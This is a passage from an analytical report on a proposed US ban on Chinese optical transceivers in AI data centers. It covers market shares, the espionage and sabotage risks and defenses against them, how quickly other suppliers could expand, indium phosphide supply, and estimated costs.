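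The estimate that 50 to 70% of installed modules of all speeds are Chinese lies between Frost & Sullivan's figures of 48% for 400G and 73% for 800G and above. It assumes that, at each speed, US operators bought roughly the same share of their modules from Chinese suppliers as the rest of the world did, which nobody has shown. The share could be far outside this range for an operator that bought mainly from Coherent or mainly from Innolight.

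The largest uncertainty is NVIDIA's mix of suppliers. If Fabrinet made most of NVIDIA's modules, the Chinese share of new US purchases could be below 60%. Frost & Sullivan's rankings cover only modules sold to other companies, so they exclude any that equipment makers build for their own products. Including any that American companies build this way would lower the Chinese share.

Most of the data measure revenue, but an operator facing a shortage is more concerned with the number of modules. If Chinese modules are cheaper, as Counterpoint's figures imply, Chinese suppliers' share of units would be higher than their share of revenue. The estimates are also not fully independent, because analysts rely on many of the same company accounts. The Wuhan company paid Frost & Sullivan 500,000 yuan for the market study in its prospectus.

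Both ranges count modules by the manufacturer's nationality. The share made in China is smaller, perhaps much smaller, because Innolight and Eoptolink make modules in Thailand for American customers. No public source gives that share.

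## Could a transceiver be used to steal data or disrupt a data center?

A compromised transceiver could in principle steal data, install malware or disrupt service, the three things US officials reportedly fear. Disruption would be easiest, because the module would only have to stop working properly. Theft would be harder, because a spy would have to get the copied data out of a closed network. Malware could spread only if the switch or server also had a weakness.

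No public incident appears to involve a Chinese transceiver stealing data or disrupting a data center. In *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, Schuman (2026) calls the concern valid but hypothetical for now and quotes consultants who disagree about how seriously to take it.

### Stealing data

All the traffic on a link passes through the modules at its two ends, but the DSP in an ordinary module cleans up the bits and passes them on without interpreting them. A module built for spying would need extra circuitry to pick out the interesting packets, the small labeled blocks in which networks send data. An 800G link can carry up to 1.19 billion small packets per second, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of Ethernet To 800G And MACsec Encryption*.

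Modules that can read traffic exist at lower speeds. Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues (2025) describe a 10-gigabit module in *FlexSFP*, built around a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits. They designed it for legitimate jobs such as filtering unwanted traffic, but their work appears to be the closest published research to a tampered transceiver. In their test, the module rewrote the source addresses of outgoing packets at the full 10 gigabits per second, using a table with room for 32,768 connections. The whole design used only 16% of the FPGA's basic logic cells.

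The programmable module drew about 1.5 watts, compared with 0.9 watts for an ordinary one. The team estimates it would cost $250 to $300 to make, while ordinary 10-gigabit modules sell for around $10.

Speeds of 100 gigabits per second and above would be much harder, because they need a more powerful FPGA, which takes up more space and gives off more heat. Even at 10 gigabits, Tulumello and colleagues consider the module incapable of inspecting packet contents in detail. An 800G module would have to handle 80 times as much traffic, but it would have a larger case and more power, and a state could pay for a custom chip. The prototype therefore does not set an upper limit on what is possible.

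A hobbyist's test of a commercial module shows some of the practical problems with using a transceiver to steal data. *Ghost in the ethernet optic* (benjojo, 2022) describes a $150 gigabit module from the Russian company Plumspace that contains a small Linux computer. The module could copy selected packets to that computer, and a more expensive software package could forward copies to another machine. But the computer could handle only 125 megabits per second, an eighth of the link's speed, and could send data through an encrypted tunnel at only about 10 megabits per second. The module was also much longer than a normal one, and its case reached 55 to 60°C.

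Storing the traffic for later would not help much. The Plumspace module had about 4 gigabytes of storage, which traffic in one direction of an 800G link would fill in 0.04 seconds. Cignal AI notes that ordinary transceivers cannot store or analyze traffic.

A module connects only to the equipment at each end of its link, so copied data would also have to cross the operator's network and leave through an internet gateway. The network between GPUs may not have such a gateway, and an operator that monitors its gateways might notice the extra traffic. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* calls the motives for the ban murky, partly because it is not easy to get data out through a transceiver.

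Radio signals could carry data out without using the operator's network, but they require a receiver nearby. In *Data Exfiltration through Electromagnetic Covert Channel of Wired Industrial Control Systems*, Sachintha, Le-Khac and colleagues (2022) used compromised firmware to leak data from a wired network at 10 bits per second, up to two meters away. At that rate, a one-megabyte file would take more than nine days. *Reflecthernet* reports a small implant that exposed traffic on a 100-megabit copper link to a radio probe, but an 800G link is 8,000 times faster.

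If a module had a route to the internet, even a slow leak could be serious. A password or encryption key fits in a few packets. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte, roughly the size of a large AI model, would take about nine days. But one module would see only a fraction of a model spread over thousands of chips, so a spy would need many compromised modules, or luck in where the operator installed them.

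### Installing malware

A manufacturer could easily put malicious code in its own module because it writes the firmware, but getting that code to run on the switch or server would be much harder.

An attack might use either of the module's two connections, one of which is the management connection. According to LINK-PP's *SFP Compatibility Guide*, a switch reads a module's identification data over a two-wire link and can disable the port if it does not recognize the module. The module sends this data in response to the switch's requests, so an attack would depend on a flaw in how the switch handles those responses. Cignal AI stresses that a transceiver has no external management connection of its own, and that the equipment managing it is not Chinese.

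The other is the data connection, where a module like the *FlexSFP* prototype could alter packets on their way to a server. The server would still have to accept and run the altered data, which encryption and integrity checks are designed to prevent.

Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, told Schuman that malware fears deserve attention because modern transceivers often contain firmware, memory and management interfaces. Aman Mahapatra, of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech, called the transceiver a "comparatively dumb device" and the near-term espionage risk "thin". Both descriptions are accurate, but having firmware does not necessarily mean a transceiver can take over a switch.

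The FCC's general case against Chinese components has the same gap when applied to transceivers. Chris McGuire told the agency that a compromised semiconductor can subvert the whole device because component firmware runs beneath the operating system. That is a good argument about a switch's main processor, but a transceiver's microcontroller normally controls only the transceiver. The FCC itself says the danger depends on a component's function, its privileges and how the manufacturer has integrated it.

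Attackers have used other small devices against the computers they plug into. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) describes an attack in which altered firmware made a USB device, such as a thumb drive, appear to be a different type of device. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019), a study of a hardware backdoor in a high-security USB drive, also recounts allegations that the US National Security Agency intercepted Cisco routers during shipment and modified their firmware. If those allegations are true, buying from a trusted manufacturer is not enough, because someone else can tamper with the product in transit.

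### Disrupting service

A module could disrupt a link by turning off its laser or introducing errors into the signal. This would need little or no extra hardware, since the firmware already helps control the laser. The module would not have to read packets, break encryption or send anything out of the building.

AI clusters are vulnerable to this kind of sabotage because faults on a small share of links can slow or stop a whole job. Optical links already fail often, so operators might mistake gradual sabotage for poor manufacturing.

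A sudden failure of many modules would be obvious but slow to repair. Replacing the 18,432 modules in Cisco's 4,608-GPU design would take about 1,500 hours of labor at five minutes per module, and the operator would need thousands of spares from another supplier.

A saboteur would still have to make the modules fail at a useful moment. The FCC warns that malicious logic can lie dormant for years before being activated, and that components can accept firmware updates and respond to remote signals. But a module inside a closed network would be hard to signal from outside, and new firmware normally reaches it through the operator's own equipment, so a maker would probably have to build in any hidden fault before shipping.

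The FCC cites AcidRain, malware that wiped modems in Europe in 2022, as an example of disruption through network hardware. The case shows how much damage disabling equipment can do, but it is not evidence that a supplier would sabotage its own customers, because the attackers did not make the modems.

A proven act of sabotage would also probably end much of Innolight's and Eoptolink's business outside China, which brings in most of their revenue. That potential loss makes an attack unlikely in peacetime, but it would be less of a deterrent in a war or if Beijing forced the companies to cooperate. Tsukerman's worst case is interference with critical infrastructure during a period of high political tension.

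### Defenses at AI-cluster speeds

Operators have several ways to reduce these risks without a ban, though the best protection against theft does nothing to stop sabotage.

| Defense | Data theft | Malware | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | Hides the contents of traffic | Exposes altered traffic, but does not protect the management connection | No protection |
| Signed firmware | Stops outsiders, not the maker | Stops outsiders, not the maker | Stops outsiders, not the maker |
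| Inspection | May find added hardware | May miss hidden code | May miss hidden code |
| Mixed sourcing | Reduces the number of links exposed to one maker | Reduces the number of machines exposed to one maker | Can keep part of the network running |

The usual form of link encryption is MACsec, a standard that protects Ethernet traffic between two neighboring devices. If the network card or switch chip encrypts the data before it reaches the module, the module carries the contents only in encrypted form. Rambus, which sells MACsec technology, explains that the sender's and receiver's addresses stay visible and that the receiving device drops any packet that fails an integrity check. A malicious module could therefore still detect which devices were communicating, or corrupt packets so that the receiver would drop them.

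Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* points out that MACsec decrypts data at every switch, so operators must trust each switch along the route. This is not a problem with a suspect transceiver, because it sits between the points where data is encrypted and decrypted. A newer option in the Ultra Ethernet standard can protect traffic by job or customer and would also hide it from transceivers along the route.

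Speed used to be a bigger obstacle to encryption. According to a July 2024 presentation to an IEEE standards group, two other common forms of encryption, IPsec and TLS, could not keep up with links above 100 gigabits per second. They usually run in software, whereas MACsec can run in hardware. By August 2025, Rambus was offering a MACsec chip design for 1.6T and 3.2T ports, according to Design & Reuse (2025).

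Encryption at those speeds uses chip area and power. Marvell, which makes switch chips and DSPs, says space inside a switch chip is at "an absolute premium". None of these companies gives a cost per port. Cignal AI says hyperscalers specify MACsec in many cases, but no public figure shows how many links inside AI clusters use it.

Marvell is now moving MACsec out of the switch and into the modules that connect distant data centers. This saves space in the switch, but the module then receives the data unencrypted, so MACsec no longer protects against a malicious module. The change affects few Chinese products so far, because non-Chinese companies dominate this long-distance market. If the industry also moved encryption into the short-range modules that Innolight sells, buyers would have to trust the module maker much more.

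A digital signature lets a module reject firmware that did not come from an approved source. It protects against a hacker installing altered code, but not against a malicious manufacturer with the signing key. Under the SPDM standard, a switch or server can also check a component's identity and measure its firmware. The operator would need to compare that measurement with one from a trusted version, ideally one that an independent laboratory had reviewed. Each update would need a new review. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* shows that the hardware behind such checks can have flaws.

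Flavio Villanustre, head of information security at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that testing and quality controls would be more reasonable than a blanket ban. Companies such as Tempest already sell services to authenticate modules and find counterfeits. Inspectors might find added hardware with a microscope or a power reading, but the *FlexSFP* prototype used only about 0.6 watts more than an ordinary module, which would be 2% of the 30 watts that Huang gave for a fast transceiver.

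Inspectors could not practically test every module in depth, so they would have to rely on samples. If 1% of the modules in a large shipment had altered hardware, taking apart 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered module. If a spy had altered only ten of the 18,432 modules in Cisco's design, the same sample size would give about a 15% chance. Both figures assume inspectors would recognize the alteration. The FCC says malicious features built into a chip can be exceptionally difficult to detect, and standard security software generally does not look for them.

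Buying from several makers limits the damage that one of them can do, but only if the operator plans where the modules go. Suppose a cluster has equal numbers of modules from two suppliers, and all of one supplier's modules fail. Each link needs a working module at both ends, so if the operator had mixed the modules at random, only about a quarter of the links would survive. Using the same supplier at both ends of each link would save half the links. If the operator instead split whole clusters evenly between the two suppliers, half the clusters would keep working fully.

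The operator would have to qualify more products and stock more kinds of spares. It would also need a non-Chinese source, since buying from both Innolight and Eoptolink would help little against an attack ordered by the Chinese government.

### Acting before an incident

Supporters of a ban argue that the government should not wait for an attack. "Transceivers definitely pose a risk," Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters, according to Tom's Hardware. He wants to secure the data center supply chain while the industry is still expanding. Hudson Institute scholars David Feith and Michael Sobolik said in their comment on the FCC's component rule that the risks from such components are especially high in data centers.

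According to Cignal AI, Reuters reported that China hawks in the administration wanted to avoid another situation like the one with Huawei. An article published after the FCC's 2022 ban by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said that equipment from Huawei and four other Chinese companies was so deeply embedded that removing the risk would take years and billions of dollars.

Cignal AI rejects the comparison with Huawei and says there is "no bona fide security risk". Huawei's network equipment had outside management connections, which transceivers lack. Cignal also puts the value of all the Huawei equipment ever deployed in the United States at about $150 million, far less than that of the Chinese optics now in use.

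That difference in scale could also be an argument for acting early. But transceivers are much easier to remove than Huawei's equipment was, because technicians can unplug them without replacing the switch, and operators already buy new ones with each generation. The United States is therefore more likely to become dependent on Chinese factories than on particular Chinese modules.

A ban on new models would not remove the security risk quickly, because Chinese modules already installed could stay. They make up 50 to 70% of the modules in US AI data centers, by the estimate given earlier. If officials believe Chinese modules may contain hidden code, they would be leaving most of the exposure in place for years. Officials could reply that gradual replacement is better than none, and that faster modules will contain more capable chips.

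*U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says the United States has offered "no evidence" of the reported threats. The Chinese embassy urged Washington to "stop smearing Chinese companies", according to Tom's Hardware. Both have an interest in the outcome, but no US agency has published evidence against a transceiver. US officials might have classified evidence, though nothing in the press reports suggests that they do.

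Techdirt's *Trump’s Bumbling, Racist Anti-China Protectionism Extends To Data Centers* (2026) argues that the administration mostly uses national security as a pretext for protectionism, while weakening the country's cyber defenses. The article does not examine how transceivers work, so it tells us more about the government's possible motives than about the risk. Mahapatra objects on more practical grounds that security chiefs who move money from software and identity protection to this threat are reacting to headlines.

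People also disagree about whether banning products by origin makes them safer. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy scholars, objected to the router ban because a router assembled in the United States with badly written software is as easy to hijack as a foreign one. This argument is strong for accidental flaws but weaker for deliberate sabotage, where it matters who controls the manufacturer.

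### The risk that China withholds supply

China could harm US data centers by refusing to sell them transceivers, without tampering with any. The three reported fears don't include this, but the US government's recent security findings treat it as a separate danger. According to Fenwick, the March 2026 finding on routers listed a supply chain vulnerability and a cybersecurity risk separately. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports the same division in the July findings on inverters and robots.

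The supply risk may be the stronger argument for a transceiver ban. The Foundation for American Innovation describes US dependence on Innolight and Eoptolink as a hidden source of leverage for China. That argument holds even if no module is compromised. Two equipment vendors told Fierce Network that the government's real aim might be to remove a chokepoint in critical infrastructure.

Encryption and inspection would not protect the United States from an embargo. It would need spare modules and factories outside China's control, and those factories would need enough parts to keep running if China restricted exports of materials and components. A ban could encourage companies to build such factories by guaranteeing them customers, but until the factories opened, it would cut off some of the supply that officials fear losing.

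## How quickly could other suppliers replace the Chinese ones?

Other suppliers would probably need at least two or three years to replace Innolight and Eoptolink in the US market, even if they assembled the modules in Southeast Asia. Moving the whole supply chain to the United States could take five to ten years. A ban that covered only new models would give the other suppliers some time to prepare, because operators could keep buying the Chinese modules that the FCC had already authorized.

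The main limit on module supply today is a shortage of lasers. After a ban, some of the lasers that now go into Chinese modules could go to other makers, and the harder problem would be assembling and testing enough modules elsewhere.

### Who could make the modules?

Non-Chinese manufacturers have slightly less capacity than the companies they would have to replace. TrendForce expects Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, another Chinese exporter, to have about 46% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for optical modules in 2026, according to I-Connect007. Other Chinese makers have about 10%, and non-Chinese makers have the remaining 44%. If the three exporters send about 60% of their output to the United States, as Innolight does by revenue, non-Chinese makers would have to expand capacity by nearly two-thirds to replace those shipments.

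Buyers in Europe or Asia could cover some of the gap by switching to Chinese suppliers such as Innolight, which would free modules from non-Chinese makers such as Coherent for American operators. But non-Chinese makers produce few modules at the speeds AI clusters need. In Frost & Sullivan's figures, their share of 2025 revenue from modules of 800G and above was at most 27%.

**Coherent** is the largest alternative to the Chinese suppliers. Its revenue reached $2.37 billion in the quarter to September 30, 2026, up 50% from a year earlier, and its data center revenue grew 85%, according to Ehsan's *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter* (2026). The company expects its first $3 billion quarter by mid-2027 and its first $4 billion quarter in the year to June 2028.

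Reaching $4 billion a quarter would add about $1.6 billion to Coherent's quarterly revenue. Even if all of that growth came from modules for American buyers, it would not replace Innolight's US sales, which were roughly $1.9 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, let alone Eoptolink's as well. Coherent also isn't catching up, because Innolight took in more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

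Customers have already reserved much of the new output. By August, they had effectively booked all of Coherent's production for the year to June 2027, with orders extending into 2028, according to Burke's *Coherent Q4 FY 2026 Earnings* (2026). Some long-term agreements run to the end of the decade and commit buyers to minimum payments. An operator that lost its Chinese supplier therefore could not count on getting more from Coherent.

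Coherent has opened new plants in Malaysia and Vietnam and also uses outside manufacturers, according to StatementDog's *Coherent Corp (COHR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. It has more than 20 production sites in the United States, including one in Sherman, Texas, that makes lasers and other critical transceiver parts. After the reports of a ban, several customers asked Coherent about its manufacturing options, and chief executive Jim Anderson said it was open to making more transceivers in the United States. However, one equipment vendor told Fierce Network that nobody was building transceivers there "at any volume".

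**Lumentum** is growing faster but is much smaller. Its Systems segment, which sells modules and optical circuit switches, had revenue of $357 million in the quarter to June 27, 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. That is about a ninth of Innolight's quarterly revenue. Lumentum shipped a record number of 800G modules and its first 1.6T modules, but shortages of some components kept shipments below demand.

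Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said the company's 1.6T modules had in many cases reached the market before those of larger competitors, according to 鲍 in *Lumentum电话会*. But Counterpoint found that Innolight dominates early 1.6T orders, which suggests that any such lead has not yet brought Lumentum comparable volume.

The chipmaker Marvell agreed in November to buy Lumentum for $115 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2028, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*. The combined company would make DSPs, lasers and modules. But the purchase does not add a factory, and until it closes, Marvell and Lumentum remain separate suppliers to Innolight.

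Counterpoint Research thinks **Applied Optoelectronics**, a Texas company, would also gain orders and pricing power in the long run. The company was too small in 2025 to reach Frost & Sullivan's top ten, which consists of eight Chinese companies, Coherent and Lumentum. No Taiwanese or Japanese company is on the list either. Japan matters more as a source of lasers than of transceivers, with Mitsubishi Electric and Lumentum both making lasers there.

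**Contract manufacturers**, which build modules that other companies design, could expand without developing their own products. TrendForce expects US operators to turn to contract manufacturers outside China. Fabrinet, which already builds modules for NVIDIA in Thailand, is an obvious candidate. But these manufacturers need designs from their customers, and they compete with other module makers for the same lasers.

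### NVIDIA's claim on new capacity

On March 2, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would invest $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent. It also committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of products from each company and obtained rights to some of their future capacity. The Lumentum agreement covers advanced laser components, according to NVIDIA (2026). Coherent (2026) says its agreement covers both these components and optical networking products.

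The money should help both companies build factories sooner. But the capacity rights could leave less supply for operators that don't buy their optics through NVIDIA. Google may be the most exposed, given its reported reliance on Innolight and Eoptolink.

Coherent has since signed another contract, worth about $20 billion over five years, with an AI company it has not named. The contract is for PhotonLink, which integrates optics around the chip, and revenue from the contract will not start growing until early 2028.

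### Lasers and indium phosphide

Anderson said in August that lasers, not assembly or testing, were limiting Coherent's output. Coherent made about 80% more indium phosphide lasers in the June quarter than a year earlier, and those lasers take about another quarter to reach customers inside modules. Lumentum's output of electro-absorption modulated lasers was about 30% short of demand, and its wafer capacity in Japan was fully committed, according to Converge Digest.

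Manufacturers make these lasers on indium phosphide wafers, whose small size limits production. Most of the world's output still comes from 3- and 4-inch wafers, whereas silicon plants use 12-inch ones, according to NVIDIA's *Coherent Breaks Ground on Expanded Texas Facility, Scaling AI’s Optical Backbone*. Coherent is moving from 3-inch to 6-inch wafers, which have four times the area, so each wafer yields roughly four times as many lasers, at about half the cost.

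| When | Company | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 (done) | Coherent | Indium phosphide capacity doubled in a year, using 6-inch wafers in Texas and Sweden |
| December 2026 quarter | Lumentum | More than 50% more electro-absorption modulated lasers than a year earlier |
| First half of 2027 | Coherent | Third 6-inch site, in Zurich |
| End of 2027 | Coherent | Capacity more than doubles again |
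| Early 2028 | Lumentum | New indium phosphide plant in Greensboro |

The Greensboro date comes from MarketBeat. Coherent also broke ground on a larger building in Sherman in June 2026. NVIDIA describes a $50 million federal grant for the project, but the Department of Commerce (2026) had signed only a letter of intent for up to that amount. The sum is small compared with Coherent's capital spending of $776 million in the September quarter.

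A ban would not by itself increase the number of lasers the industry needs. If Innolight and Eoptolink could not sell new models in the United States, they would need fewer lasers from their American and Japanese suppliers. Makers of replacement modules could buy those lasers instead.

This would help less if many Chinese modules contain Chinese lasers. The vendor who spoke to Fierce Network said "most lasers come through China", which could mean that Chinese companies make them, or only that foreign lasers pass through Chinese factories on their way into modules. The difference would matter if the ban covered parts as well as finished modules.

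### Assembly, yield and qualification

Even with enough lasers, other makers would need factories to put them into modules. Counterpoint Research says Western suppliers lack the cleanrooms, automated packaging lines and high yields needed to take over the two Chinese companies' volume. Anderson's remark about lasers is compatible with this, since Coherent can assemble modules for the lasers it has now but may not be able to assemble Innolight's share as well.

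Yield, the proportion of finished modules that work, matters more when lasers are scarce, because a module that fails its final test can waste good parts. Lumentum has improved its yields, but Converge Digest reports that its profit margins on transceivers are still lower than its peers'. Smaller volumes and the cost of buying lasers from other companies are two reasons, and lower yields may be another. Lumentum expected to use its own continuous-wave lasers in only about 20% of its modules in the June quarter.

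New assembly lines would probably open fastest in Southeast Asia, where much of the skilled workforce already lives. One vendor told Fierce Network that the industry had organized its supply chains around production in Malaysia or China. A company that built a factory in Texas would have to train workers and either bring its component suppliers along or ship in the parts.

The last step is qualification, in which a buyer checks that a module works with its switches and network cards, keeps errors low, stays cool enough and lasts. Counterpoint and Sameh Boujelbene of the research firm Dell'Oro Group expect qualification to slow a switch away from Chinese suppliers, but neither says by how much. Standard reliability tests can run for 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, and a buyer also needs time for trials in its own network and for any fixes. Six months to a year seems a reasonable estimate for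 qualifying an unfamiliar supplier.

Coherent and Lumentum should need less time because they already sell to large operators. A new Innolight model would also have to pass qualification, so an operator that began testing a non-Chinese alternative at the same time might face no delay. The delay would be longest for operators that waited for the FCC to publish its rule, and for those that turned to a new factory or a contract manufacturer they had never used.

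### Two years or ten?

Counterpoint Research said that Western suppliers could not absorb the volume of the Chinese suppliers Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months. That puts full replacement more than two years away, though Counterpoint did not say when it would happen. Some accounts misreport its estimate as saying that replacement would take 12 to 24 months.

US technology executives told White House officials that American companies could need up to a decade to comply, according to two people cited in the Reuters article that AsiaOne carried. The article does not say what the executives thought compliance would involve. A decade would be hard to justify if operators only had to buy new models from Coherent's plant in Malaysia, but more plausible if the modules and most of their parts had to come from the United States.

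The two vendors who spoke to Fierce Network gave estimates for tasks of different sizes, which helps explain why the other figures differ so much.

| Estimate | Who gave it | Task | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 years | Counterpoint Research | Replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's full volume with Western suppliers' modules | Sells research to the industry |
| 2 to 3 years | Two equipment vendors | Set up rushed production in the United States | Would have to pay for new factories |
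| 5 to 10 years | The same vendors | Move the entire supply chain to the United States | Would have to pay for new factories |
| Up to 10 years | US technology executives | "Comply"; details not reported | Oppose the measure |

Operators that buy Chinese modules benefit from long estimates of replacement time, which support their case for dropping or delaying the ban. Coherent and Lumentum would win orders from a ban, so they benefit from looking ready to expand, but reports of sold-out factories also help them raise prices and reassure investors. Coherent told investors in November that it saw no marked risk of oversupply up to 2028, according to Caixin's *Coherent数据中心业务营收增79% 预计光模块需求持续增长* (2026).

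Reuters described a ban on new models, which would remove Chinese supply one generation at a time. None of these estimates matches that scenario. Counterpoint assumes that Chinese supply would have to be replaced quickly.

Supply would probably be tightest in 2027. Operators will want newer and cheaper versions of 1.6T modules that year, before Coherent has completed its next doubling of laser capacity and before Lumentum's Greensboro plant opens. Non-Chinese makers would be better placed to supply 3.2T modules, which Cignal AI expects to enter production in 2028. But demand for fast modules is rising so quickly that these makers could meet their expansion targets and still not produce enough.

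The rule's wording could also undo much of this progress. If the FCC listed all foreign-produced transceivers, modules from Coherent's plants in Malaysia and Vietnam or Fabrinet's in Thailand would need Conditional Approvals, and the speed of replacement would depend partly on how quickly officials granted them.

### Could China cut off indium phosphide?

According to a Reuters source, US companies warned the White House that China might retaliate by banning exports of indium phosphide, a manufactured compound of indium and phosphorus. China refines most of the world's indium, and in February 2025 it began requiring export licenses for indium phosphide. China could therefore slow shipments by delaying licenses, without announcing a ban.

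TrendForce warns that China could also restrict materials used later in production, either the plain indium phosphide wafers on which manufacturers build lasers or epitaxial wafers, which already have the laser's thin crystal layers grown on them. Either restriction would worsen a shortage that the transceiver ban had already deepened.

New American laser plants would not remove this weakness. The federal money proposed for Sherman would pay for equipment and cleanrooms to make devices on indium phosphide wafers, but the Department of Commerce does not mention refining indium. Coherent says it has secured the wafers and other inputs for its expansion through 2027. Burke does not report where they come from, and a supply contract would help little if the Chinese government refused to license the shipment.

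An indium phosphide embargo would also hurt China. If foreign laser makers ran short of the material, Innolight and Eoptolink would run short of lasers for the modules they sell around the world. A long, complete embargo is therefore unlikely for now, though Beijing could still delay selected shipments to pressure Washington. The Trump administration already faces Chinese controls on rare-earth minerals, according to AsiaOne.

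This restraint could weaken as China's laser industry grows. StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* lists new Chinese indium phosphide plants as possible competition for Lumentum, but says they have had no real effect yet. If those plants could supply Innolight, China would lose much less by withholding indium phosphide from American companies.

The companies that raised the threat had an interest in making the ban look dangerous, but TrendForce separately reached a similar conclusion. The risk exists even without a transceiver ban, so stockpiling wafers or buying more of them from outside China would be worthwhile either way.

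### Co-packaged optics and copper

Operators could also reduce their dependence on Chinese modules by using fewer of them. Co-packaged optics, which are built into the switch, would reduce the number most. Cisco's two-layer design uses four modules per GPU, three of them in switches. If every switch had co-packaged optics, only the module in the network card would remain. In designs with 1.6T modules in the switches, the number would fall from 2.5 per GPU to one.

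Few operators will be able to make that change before 2028:

- **Coherent** expected its first revenue from co-packaged optics in the December 2026 quarter. It expects products for the links between GPUs in a scale-up network to start contributing in the second half of 2027.
- **Lumentum** expects demand for the high-power lasers used in co-packaged optics to take off in the second half of 2027. Its leading customer should begin large-scale deployment in 2028.

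Near-packaged optics should reach the market in 2027 or 2028, according to Wupen Yuen, a Lumentum executive quoted by 鲍. Burke reports that nearly all of Coherent's large customers already have a program for one technology or the other. But customers with a program have not necessarily bought anything, and Patel and colleagues expected hyperscalers to move slowly.

These products would bring more of the work to American suppliers. Coherent makes lasers, optical chips, fiber assemblies and several other parts for co-packaged systems, and NVIDIA's co-packaged switches use Coherent's external laser modules. But the lasers still need indium phosphide, so the change would reduce dependence on Chinese assembly but not on Chinese materials. Lumentum also already can't meet demand for the high-power lasers.

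Some of the new optics will go into links that do not use pluggable modules today. NVIDIA plans to connect 576 GPUs across eight racks in a single scale-up network, which is too large for copper alone. Lasers used in those links will not be available for modules that could replace Chinese ones.

Copper has little room to replace optics because its reach is so short. An operator could put the first switch back inside the rack and connect it to the network cards with copper, which would remove two of the four modules per GPU in Cisco's design. But the operator would have to redesign its racks and network, and would still need optical modules between the switches.

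Optical circuit switches could also reduce the number of transceivers a data center needs. They redirect light without turning it into electrical signals, so they need no transceivers themselves. Coherent and Lumentum both sell them, and Lumentum doubled its shipments between the March and June quarters of 2026. But they set up fixed paths instead of reading each packet's destination, so they can replace ordinary switches only where traffic is predictable enough to plan routes in advance.

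## What would the ban cost operators and vendors?

No official or independent estimate of what a transceiver ban would cost appears to exist. An illustrative calculation suggests that higher module prices would add less than 1% to the cost of an AI cluster. Delay would cost much more. Leaving a finished cluster idle for one month would cost more than paying a 25% premium on every module that had to come from a new supplier.

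Among vendors, Innolight and Eoptolink have the most to lose. At first, US module makers would gain mainly from higher prices, because they have few spare modules to sell.

### What analysts have estimated

Analysts expect higher costs but have not put a figure on them. Cignal AI predicts that prices and lead times will rise and data center construction will slow. Schuman calls higher costs for replacement products "all but certain". In Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*, Jimmy Yu of Dell'Oro Group says modules are already in short supply, so any disruption would sharply raise prices for everyone, not just hyperscalers.

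The nearest independent estimate is for a different policy, a 100% tariff on semiconductors and products containing them. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* finds that such a tariff would add about $1.4 trillion to US data center investment of more than $2.7 trillion by 2030. The figure is large because semiconductors account for about 54% of that spending, and the tariff would roughly double their price. Optical modules are a much smaller share of spending. Innolight's managers told investors in July 2026 that modules may once have made up less than 5% of cloud companies' capital spending, though the share was rising, according to Wallstreetcn's *中际旭创电话会* (2026).

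### What fast modules cost

Large buyers negotiate module prices privately, so few are public. The blog theshuffledeep puts an 800G module at about $500 to $800. A blog is weak evidence, but sales figures suggest a similar price. Cignal AI counted more than 42 million modules of 400G and above shipped in 2025, split between 400G and 800G, in a market worth just over $19 billion. If the two speeds sold in equal numbers and an 800G module cost twice as much as a 400G one, an 800G module would have cost about $600. The actual average for 800G was probably a little lower, because the $19 billion also includes slower modules and some parts.

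Other market totals give a wider range of prices per module. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) values the 2025 market for AI transceivers at $16.5 billion. Dividing that by the 24 million modules of 800G and above that TrendForce counted for that year gives about $690 each. Frost & Sullivan's revenue figure for the same speeds gives about $400. The two firms probably define the market differently.

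Patel and colleagues assumed a price of $1,000 for a generic 1.6T module in January 2026. In July, a rumor spread that two smaller Chinese makers were quoting $600. Innolight called a meeting with investors to deny it, and said its own 1.6T prices for 2027 would be "far higher" than $600. It added that one quote was a poor guide to prices, because 1.6T modules differ in laser type and range. Innolight had an interest in denying a price war, but a 40% cut would be surprising in a shortage. Cignal AI found in June that a lack of components was slowing the usual price declines.

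NVIDIA-branded modules cost more. Patel and colleagues estimate that networking makes up 15% of the cost of a GB300 cluster with three layers of switches, and that transceivers make up 60% of the networking cost at NVIDIA's prices. Transceivers therefore make up about 9% of the cluster's total cost.

### An illustration for one cluster

The extra purchase cost is the number of AI chips × modules per chip × price per module × the share of modules that must be replaced × the price premium. The cost of delay is the cluster's capital cost ÷ its useful life in years × the delay in years. The table gives the inputs for a cluster of 18,432 GPUs. The last two inputs are assumptions.

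| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 18,432 | Two-layer GB300 design described by Patel and colleagues |
| Modules per chip | 2.5 | Same design: one 800G module and one and a half 1.6T modules |
| Average price per module | $840 | $600 for 800G and $1,000 for 1.6T |
| Share to be replaced | 70% | Middle of the estimated Chinese share of new purchases |
| Price premium | 25% | What manufacturers expect for US-made gear |
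| Capital cost | $60,000 per chip | Assumption; excludes the building |
| Useful life | 5 years | Assumption |

An equipment vendor told Fierce Network that customers expect to pay 5 to 7% more for American-made gear, while manufacturers expect a premium closer to 25%. Modules from Malaysia or Thailand might carry a smaller premium, and a severe shortage could produce a much larger one.

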